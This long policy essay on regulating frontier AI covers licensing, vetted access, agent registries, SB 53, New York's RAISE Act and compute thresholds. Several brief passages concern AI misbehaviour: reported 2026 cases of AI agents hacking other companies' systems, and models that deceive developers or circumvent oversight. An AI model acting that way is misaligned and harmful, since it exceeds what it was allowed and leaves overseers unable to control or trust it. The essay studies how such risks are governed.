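The most serious difficulty is that AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so licensed people would perform fewer of the consequential acts themselves. An AI system could be treated like a trainee under the reactor rules, who may touch the controls only while a licensed operator directs and watches. But if AI agents made 1,000 code changes a day, an engineer who spent five minutes on each would need about 83 hours to review them. A company could employ more reviewers, or it could have the engineer approve most changes without reading them, in which case the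 approval would provide little assurance. Licensing programmers would therefore cover a shrinking share of the risk, even if all of them complied.

Nuclear regulation is already adapting to reactors that depend less on people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer rules for reactors, as the compliance site CustomsMobile reproduces them, include a class of "generally licensed reactor operators". These operators don't apply individually to the Commission, because a general licence covers them if they complete the required programme. Much of the responsibility shifts to the company that runs the plant.

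### A few people with a veto

Licensing doesn't have to cover everyone who contributes, though. When American engineers submit designs for a road or building to a state agency, only the person who authorises the design needs a licence. An AI law could likewise reserve a few decisions for licensed people, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a model's weights or letting a model operate unsupervised inside the company that developed it. These decisions are rare enough for a person to study the evidence for each one, and the requirement would apply whether a human or a machine wrote the code.

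Such a veto is useful only if the person can use it without risking their career. A reactor operator's licence ends with the job, but a physician or civil engineer who is dismissed keeps the licence and can work elsewhere. An AI signatory would also need a licence that outlasts the job, along with access to test results and protection from dismissal for refusing to sign. Otherwise the company could replace them with someone more willing to sign.

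Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime shows how a government can make named executives answerable. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for what their banks had done. It took effect for banks in 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. A bank needs a regulator's approval before someone takes a senior post such as chief executive or chief risk officer, and it must state in writing what that person is responsible for. If the bank then breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The firm itself must certify every year that less senior staff who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs.

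Regulators have already used the regime to fine a technology executive. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank supervised its main supplier properly. Abarca hadn't built the platform, but he had accepted without enough evidence that the supplier was ready. An AI executive could make the same mistake by approving a release on the basis of a few reassuring test results.

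The TSB case also shows the limits of personal accountability. The penalty came long after the damage and was small by the standards of executive pay, which in AI can be far higher than at a medium-sized bank. The regime's written statement of responsibilities may be more useful for AI than its penalties, because it establishes in advance who must approve a decision. The regime works alongside rules on the firm, and a similar scheme for AI would probably also need company licences or duties.

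### Checking the people who use AI

Checks on users screen for intent, whereas an operator's exam tests skill. Skill makes a virologist safer in charge of a laboratory, but more dangerous if they want to cause an epidemic. Vetted-access programmes therefore check who someone is and why they need a capability, and limit the strongest cyber or biology functions to people who pass.

AI companies have mostly set up these programmes themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a programme that would let approved life-science research institutions use a version with fewer biological restrictions. OpenAI said it would check each institution's identity, the purpose of its work and its safety and security controls. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, asks individual security workers to verify their identity and lets companies apply for whole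 teams. Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and maintainers of critical software and did not release it generally.

In all three programmes the developer chose the criteria and judged the applicants. The developer knows its model best, but it also earns money from each customer it accepts. Public evidence on results is scarce. To evaluate such a programme, an outsider would need to know how many applicants the developer refused, how many accounts it later closed, and how much misuse came from people it had approved.

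The US system for dangerous pathogens is the closest government precedent. The FBI checks each person who wants access to listed agents such as anthrax against criminal and other records, and must repeat the check every few years. Congress strengthened the rules to require these checks after someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a long-serving anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory. If so, he would probably have passed the checks.

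As long as a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can monitor what an approved user asks it to do and withdraw access within minutes, an advantage that a pathogen laboratory lacks. The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models used nationality as a criterion for access, which is easier to verify than a research purpose but a poor guide to anyone's intentions.

### Registering AI agents

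If AI systems do work that people used to do, a government could also apply some of these rules to the systems. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a public register of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Hadfield's example is an agent given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on a retail website. Over several days it might order stock, hire people and sign contracts, and an unpaid supplier would need to know whom to sue.

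Under this proposal, each agent would have a durable, traceable identity linked to a person or company that answers for it in court. Businesses that dealt with the agent would have to check its registration, much as employers must check that a worker may legally take the job. If the agent broke the law or failed to meet safety requirements, the government could revoke its registration. Businesses would then have to stop dealing with it, which Hadfield compares to an off-switch. Foreign agents would face the same check, so the government would not need power over their developers. Hadfield proposes similar checks for buyers of frontier models. The developers of those models would have to confidentially disclose their training data, tests and known risks to the government.

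Hadfield also expects that governments may eventually need to let agents own property and be sued in their own names, as companies can. Registration alone would not be enough, because an agent without assets or insurance could not pay damages.

It is unclear what the register would identify. A reactor operator is one person, but a company can run thousands of copies of an agent, or replace the underlying model overnight while keeping the name. A workable law would have to say when a copy or an update needs a new registration. Revocation also depends on other people refusing to deal with the agent. That could work against an agent that cheats suppliers, but not against one that breaks into a computer network, because it doesn't need anyone to accept its registration.

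## Regulating the company that develops AI

Some decisions that affect safety, such as how much to spend on guarding model weights, belong to the company more than to any one employee. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore argue that frontier AI law should apply to large developers as companies and cover all their risky activities. American rules on frontier AI have since moved partway towards this.

### Why cover the whole company

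One argument for regulating the company is that some risks don't come from the properties of any model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to catch such failures. Rules on how the company handles its models would not cover any of these risks.

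Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks non-public knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. Both might pass separate tests, even though connecting them would create a serious risk. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might also be as dangerous as one large model, though none used enough training compute to trigger a rule.

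It is also hard to say what counts as a new model. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers adjust their models' weights almost weekly, and that some of these updates are more like bug fixes. Requiring a disclosure for every update might mean 50 filings a year for a single product. But if the rule covered only models trained from scratch, developers could add major capabilities through fine-tuning or new software without reporting them. Under an entity-based rule, the company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or deploying, and disclose major decisions between those reports.

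This approach still requires someone to decide which capabilities and decisions are major. But that decision is at least about risk, whereas deciding if two sets of weights are the same model is mostly a matter of definition.

The last part of the argument is that companies change more slowly than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a trigger based on spending to need fewer updates than one based on training compute, which had already missed some capable models by 2025. They also think legislators without technical training will find spending easier to follow. Coverage wouldn't depend on test results, so a company couldn't escape the law by not testing for dangerous capabilities. But companies do change, and Elon Musk's xAI, for example, is now part of SpaceX. And if research budgets across the industry doubled every year, a firm that spent $250 million today would reach a $1 billion threshold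 in two years without getting closer to the frontier.

### Banks and drug makers

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. They conclude that it makes sense to regulate drugs one product at a time, but banks and AI developers need continuing oversight of the whole firm.

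The contrast is useful but a little too simple. The US Food and Drug Administration also inspects drug factories, because a badly made batch of an approved drug can be unsafe. The comparison with banks works best for models that stay on the developer's servers, where the company can change the model or its filters at any time. Once a company has published a model's weights, it has about as much control over them as a drug maker has over tablets it has already sold.

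### Who would be covered

Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It would count work on models trained on large and varied data with the aim of broad reasoning comparable to a typical person's. They offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration. Counting planned spending would cover a new company before its first very large training run, although a company can easily understate its plans.

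One objection is that a developer could split itself up to stay below the spending threshold. For example, a developer that spends $1.8 billion a year could divide the work among three subsidiaries that spend $600 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to treat related companies as one. Under federal banking law, for instance, a company controls a bank if it holds 25% of a class of voting shares, can choose most of the directors, or has a controlling influence over management. They add that so few firms work at the frontier that a sham division would be obvious.

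This is a good answer for subsidiaries, though a careful drafter would include it in the statute, and the sample text leaves it out. It is less convincing for independent companies that cooperate by contract. If one firm trained a base model and another, with different owners, turned it into a powerful agent, a test of common control would treat them as separate.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. If a few such firms posed most of the danger, a second entity-based law could cover them. If there were many, governments might have to restrict who could possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. They admit that they have no very good answer, but they recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient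 and argue that the leading companies would still need oversight because new capabilities usually appear at those companies first.

By itself, entity-based regulation suits risks that arise inside a handful of large companies, such as a model deceiving its developer during training. It is much less effective against a small group that misuses a model anyone can download.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what covered companies should have to do. The lightest rules would only require them to disclose their risks and safety practices. Stronger rules might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for risky decisions. The strictest rules would resemble the oversight of nuclear plants.

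### Bank examiners

Bank supervision is an example of continuing oversight. US regulators must examine most banks on site at least once a year, and smaller banks in good condition at least every 18 months. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work year-round. They read internal documents, interview staff and give the bank confidential ratings from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

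When examiners find a problem, they usually begin by telling the bank privately to fix it. If the bank doesn't, the regulator can issue a formal order, fine it or remove its executives. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The limit lasted until June 2025. It applied to the whole firm because the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's management and risk controls, and banning one type of account would not have fixed those.

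Examiners can still find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank act. An AI regulator would probably have even less time, since capabilities can change a lot within a few months. It would also have no standard as well established as a minimum capital ratio, which lets a bank regulator intervene without first settling whether the bank is safe.

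### Nuclear site licences

A nuclear operating licence covers a particular plant and site, initially for up to 40 years. The company must keep to detailed operating limits, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can amend, suspend or revoke the licence. Since the late 1970s the commission has also stationed resident inspectors at plants. Its rules require the company to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

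The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can act on how a company runs its plant as well as on the condition of its equipment. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

Nuclear regulators also face a version of the "new model" problem, because companies often modify their plants. A company needs permission for a change only if it meets one of several listed criteria, such as more than a minimal increase in the likely frequency of an accident. A similar test for AI would let developers fix bugs freely but require them to get permission before giving a model new capabilities. The nuclear test works because companies can compare each change with a detailed safety analysis of the plant. AI developers have nothing as reliable, so they would often have to guess whether an update had increased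 the risk.

Having inspectors on site does not guarantee effective oversight either. In late 2001 the commission's staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, because similar reactors had developed cracks. The commission let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had played a large part in the delay. A regulator of AI companies would face similar pressure whenever delaying a release might cost a company billions of dollars.

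### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as a pared-down successor that omits the earlier bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

The law combines a computing threshold for models with a revenue threshold for companies, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with most of the duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries,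 according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). This definition prevents a company from avoiding the revenue threshold simply by splitting its revenue among companies under common control.

Revenue is a worse measure than research spending for this purpose. A start-up with nothing to sell that raised $3 billion and spent it all on training in one year would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger but escape most of SB 53. The revenue test also applies with a delay, so a frontier developer whose revenue rose from $400 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 wouldn't count as large until January 2028.

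Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The framework includes how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does in response. A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). Employees who report safety concerns are protected from retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

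SB 53 therefore turns a company's promises into legal duties, but lets the company decide much of what to promise. It also creates no inspectors. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough".

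According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had released its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control. An outside group could notice that an assessment was missing, but it would have had much more trouble telling whether a published one rested on poor tests.

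In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, the kind of event SB 53 might have seemed designed to cover. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. New York's similar law suggests how such a gap can arise. It counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Its other grounds for reporting require that a model deceive its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, or that harm reach the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A break-in that only exposed another company's data might meet none of these conditions.

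*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examines how to put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a critical first step and a way to gather evidence for later policy. According to the study, California still has to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also concludes that the state needs stronger outside evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The recommendations on outside evaluation and incident information match the weaknesses that the Midas complaint and the hacking cases exposed.

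California can revise its definitions, but slowly. The Department of Technology must recommend any updates by January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. The department must take into account whether companies can tell early that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check this.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute. In 2026 the state replaced this test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's law is now similar to California's but stricter in several ways.

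| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Most duties apply to | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if someone may soon die | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
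| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The New York State Senate text covers much of what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. A company must explain in its framework how it secures unreleased weights, governs itself internally and manages the risk that a model it uses in-house will circumvent oversight. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they agree on another schedule. The Act also counts a group acting in concert as a "person", so it might cover some cooperating companies that a test of common control would miss.

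The problem of defining a new model remains, because developers must publish a report when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" one. New York addresses this by requiring each company to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. This is flexible, but a company that wants to report less can set a high threshold for what counts as substantial.

From January 2027, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its identity, owners and contacts, and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This amounts to registration rather than a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered.

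The regulator is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, so the office should have colleagues who know how to examine a firm. But under the Act, the office receives reports and has no resident examiners or power to order a company to correct a dangerous practice. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress was considering stronger bills in late 2026 but had passed none.

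### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

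The companies that signed the accord promised to set up robust internal controls, have an independent external auditor check them, and create a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). They also said they would work to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

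The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They then agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that misses the 31 December deadline faces no penalty under the accord.

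The deadlines also come in an awkward order. Companies do not need to have minimum internal standards in place until 31 January 2027, a month after they hire the auditors. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. Each company will therefore choose its auditor before it has to finish writing the standards that the auditor is supposed to check.

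Financial auditing had a similar weakness until 2002, when Congress responded to the Enron scandal by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Under Ball's earlier proposal, the government would similarly authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Participation would still be voluntary, but companies would have a financial reason to take part because certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

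### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have gone further by letting outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

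In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreed scope matters because a problem may lie just outside it. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, can inspect another part of a plant without the owner's agreement.

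Unlike bank examiners, who must keep their findings confidential, these evaluators can publish serious criticism, which could alert customers, investors and legislators. But they rely on the company's agreement for access, which examiners have by law, and they have no power to order corrections. Even if METR's staff found a problem as serious as the hole at Davis-Besse, they couldn't make Anthropic shut anything down.

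## Measuring training compute and setting thresholds

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate companies, but only those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The EU and South Korea also use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. Developers have to calculate their training compute themselves, so the counting method partly determines whom these laws cover.

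### Counting the operations

A language model learns from text that software has divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much. This comes to about six operations per parameter per token:

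**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below 10^26.

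The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on nearly as much text, 15.5 trillion tokens. K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Only these active parameters count toward training compute, so the total is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds. Counting all trillion parameters by mistake would give 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the EU's threshold. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models give the simple formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

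The guidelines also let developers work from the hardware:

**C = N × L × H × U**

Training compute can be estimated as *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*, where *N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they run in seconds, *H* is each chip's peak speed in operations per second and *U* is the share of that speed the chips achieve. For example, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at 40% of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cloud provider can make a similar estimate without seeing the model, because it knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long.

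Outsiders often have less information, since the leading American developers rarely publish parameter or token counts. The research group Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's benchmark results when it has no better evidence. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be around 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

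### What each threshold triggers

| Rule | Threshold | Status | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, images or video | Applied since August 2025 | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Applied since August 2025 | Notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
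| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | "Frontier developer" status; most duties also depend on revenue |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Risk management, user protection and reporting |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports on training plans, security of the weights and safety tests |

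The EU's higher threshold creates a presumption that the developer can challenge. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that a model will reach it, which can happen before training ends. If the developer convinces the Commission that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but someone has to notice a dangerous small model first.

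The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and fine the developer, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The National Law Review reports that the EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus delayed many of the duties for high-risk uses but not the rules on general-purpose models.

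South Korea's compute threshold triggers risk-management and user-protection duties that last for the system's whole life, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains that, besides meeting the compute threshold, the system must use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and rights.

It is unclear how many models the Korean threshold covered when the government chose it. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no Korean or foreign model had reached 10^26 FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 passed that level in February. Without figures from developers, a government and an independent research group can disagree about whether a threshold covers any models.

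### What the EU counts

The European Commission tells developers of the largest models to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, meaning training data that another model produced. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100.

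When counting training compute, developers can leave out safety testing, failed experiments, the generation of publicly available synthetic data, and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a parent model with 200 billion active parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens with it would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on those tokens and nine trillion others would take another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's official total would be 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the EU's threshold, even though its parent's training compute was ten times that threshold.

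Excluding the parent model's training compute from a distilled model's total can keep a small customer-service model from facing the same duties as a frontier model. But the resulting count is a poor measure of how much capability the smaller model gained from its parent.

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25. This seems reasonable. Heim and Koessler argue that the exact method matters little when frontier training runs grow about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals just over two months of growth.

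The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is only a guide to which models count as general-purpose. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech or play chess falls outside the rules. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as typical of models with about a billion parameters, but the eight examples in its guidelines range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The language model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, used the least compute, and one with only a billion parameters used the most, because compute also depends on the amount of training data.

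### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the company's duties then cover only the modification. The rule never applies to the original developer, whose later changes count as changes to the same model. This avoids repeated arguments over whether each update is a new model, since the original developer has to keep managing the risks anyway.

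Under the one-third rule, a company that modified Llama 3.1 405B would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to become a provider, which is more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For this model, 1% would be about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of what the rule requires. Someone could therefore remove a model's safeguards, or train it for a dangerous specialty, without becoming a provider.

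Oddly, the rule can also make a modifier's duties depend on how much the original developer chooses to reveal about its compute. Slaughter and May, also a law firm, explains that if a modifier can't reasonably know or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, it should use a third of 10^25 FLOP instead. For a model as large as Grok 4, a third of the true figure would be about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about fifty times the fallback of 3.3 × 10^24.

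### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's argument begins with scaling laws, the observed relationships between training compute and a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data. Models trained with more compute generally have lower loss, models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. None of these relationships is exact. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and compute had no other connection to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk.

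Heim and Koessler favour training compute as a threshold mainly for practical reasons. Developers know the figure early enough to secure the model's weights, and cloud providers can check it without learning how the model works. Because cost rises with compute, a threshold can also exempt students and most start-ups from regulation. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the hardware for the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

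Compute would serve only as a first filter, so most safeguards would depend on the evaluations that follow. A few precautions, such as cybersecurity, could apply as soon as a model crossed the threshold, but the regulator could drop them if they proved unnecessary. Other rules, such as those on discrimination and copyright, shouldn't depend on compute at all.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that critics of the thresholds need another way to decide which models to test. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be expensive, and only the largest companies could easily afford it. According to The Stack, Epoch AI has identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, and possibly 126 more. Epoch has found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator that tested only those would examine about a sixth as many models as one that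 tested the 201.

Using a compute threshold to decide which models to test is a good answer to complaints that the threshold covers harmless models, because testing can show that they need no further restrictions. It is a much weaker answer to the problem of dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach the testing stage and better tests can't catch them.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

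The computer scientist Sara Hooker focused on this weakness in 2024. Hooker called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited purpose of thresholds. Both sides agree that compute is a poor measure of risk, but they disagree about how many dangerous models a first filter will miss.

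Changes in how companies train models have strengthened Hooker's argument. Most scaling laws describe pretraining, the initial run in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, fine-tuning compute was usually about 1% of the pretraining total, and they knew of no large language model for which it exceeded about 14%, so they recommended counting pretraining alone. But a chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch indicated that the company had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Counting only pretraining would miss roughly half of such a model's training compute.

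The EU's broader count avoids this problem but adds together operations that may have quite different effects. A developer might gain more from reinforcement learning on programming problems than from the same amount of additional pretraining. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. By those estimates, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to pretrain could perform like one that took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the upper end of which is twice California's threshold.

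Companies can also improve results by using more compute when people run a model. The model might reason for longer before it answers, or produce many answers and select the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a system trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 by using more compute in this way. The developer would save 99% of the one-time training cost, but users would pay for the extra compute every time. That might be too expensive for a popular chatbot but affordable for an attacker who needed to solve one hard problem.

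Developers can apply the same methods to large models. If extra reasoning improved every model equally, the models with the most training compute would remain the most capable, and a threshold would still identify the frontier. But falling below the threshold would no longer be good evidence that a model was safe. Because methods like these were becoming more important, Ball and Ramakrishnan went further and preferred to regulate companies according to their research spending.

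### Should thresholds rise or fall?

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that improvements in algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a capability that once required 10^25 FLOP would require 10^24 after two and a half years. The estimate is based on older models and may understate recent progress.

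The number of models above each threshold is growing. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have used more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The growth is partly because computing keeps getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years.

These trends could require a regulator to lower or raise its threshold, depending on which models it wants to cover. Suppose it set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. To keep covering every model with the same capabilities, it would have to lower the threshold about 16-fold after three years, to around 6 × 10^23 FLOP, if algorithms improved at the estimated rate. To cover only models near the frontier, it would have to raise the threshold 125-fold over the same period if frontier compute grew fivefold a year, to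 around 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, which is about 2,000 times the lower figure.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the regulator wants to find. A rising threshold suits a law meant to detect new dangers, because these will probably appear first in the most advanced models. If a regulator already knows that a certain capability is dangerous, it has more reason to lower the threshold as that capability takes less compute to reach. But a falling threshold would eventually cover many developers, and testing models might then be less useful than protecting the likely targets of misuse.

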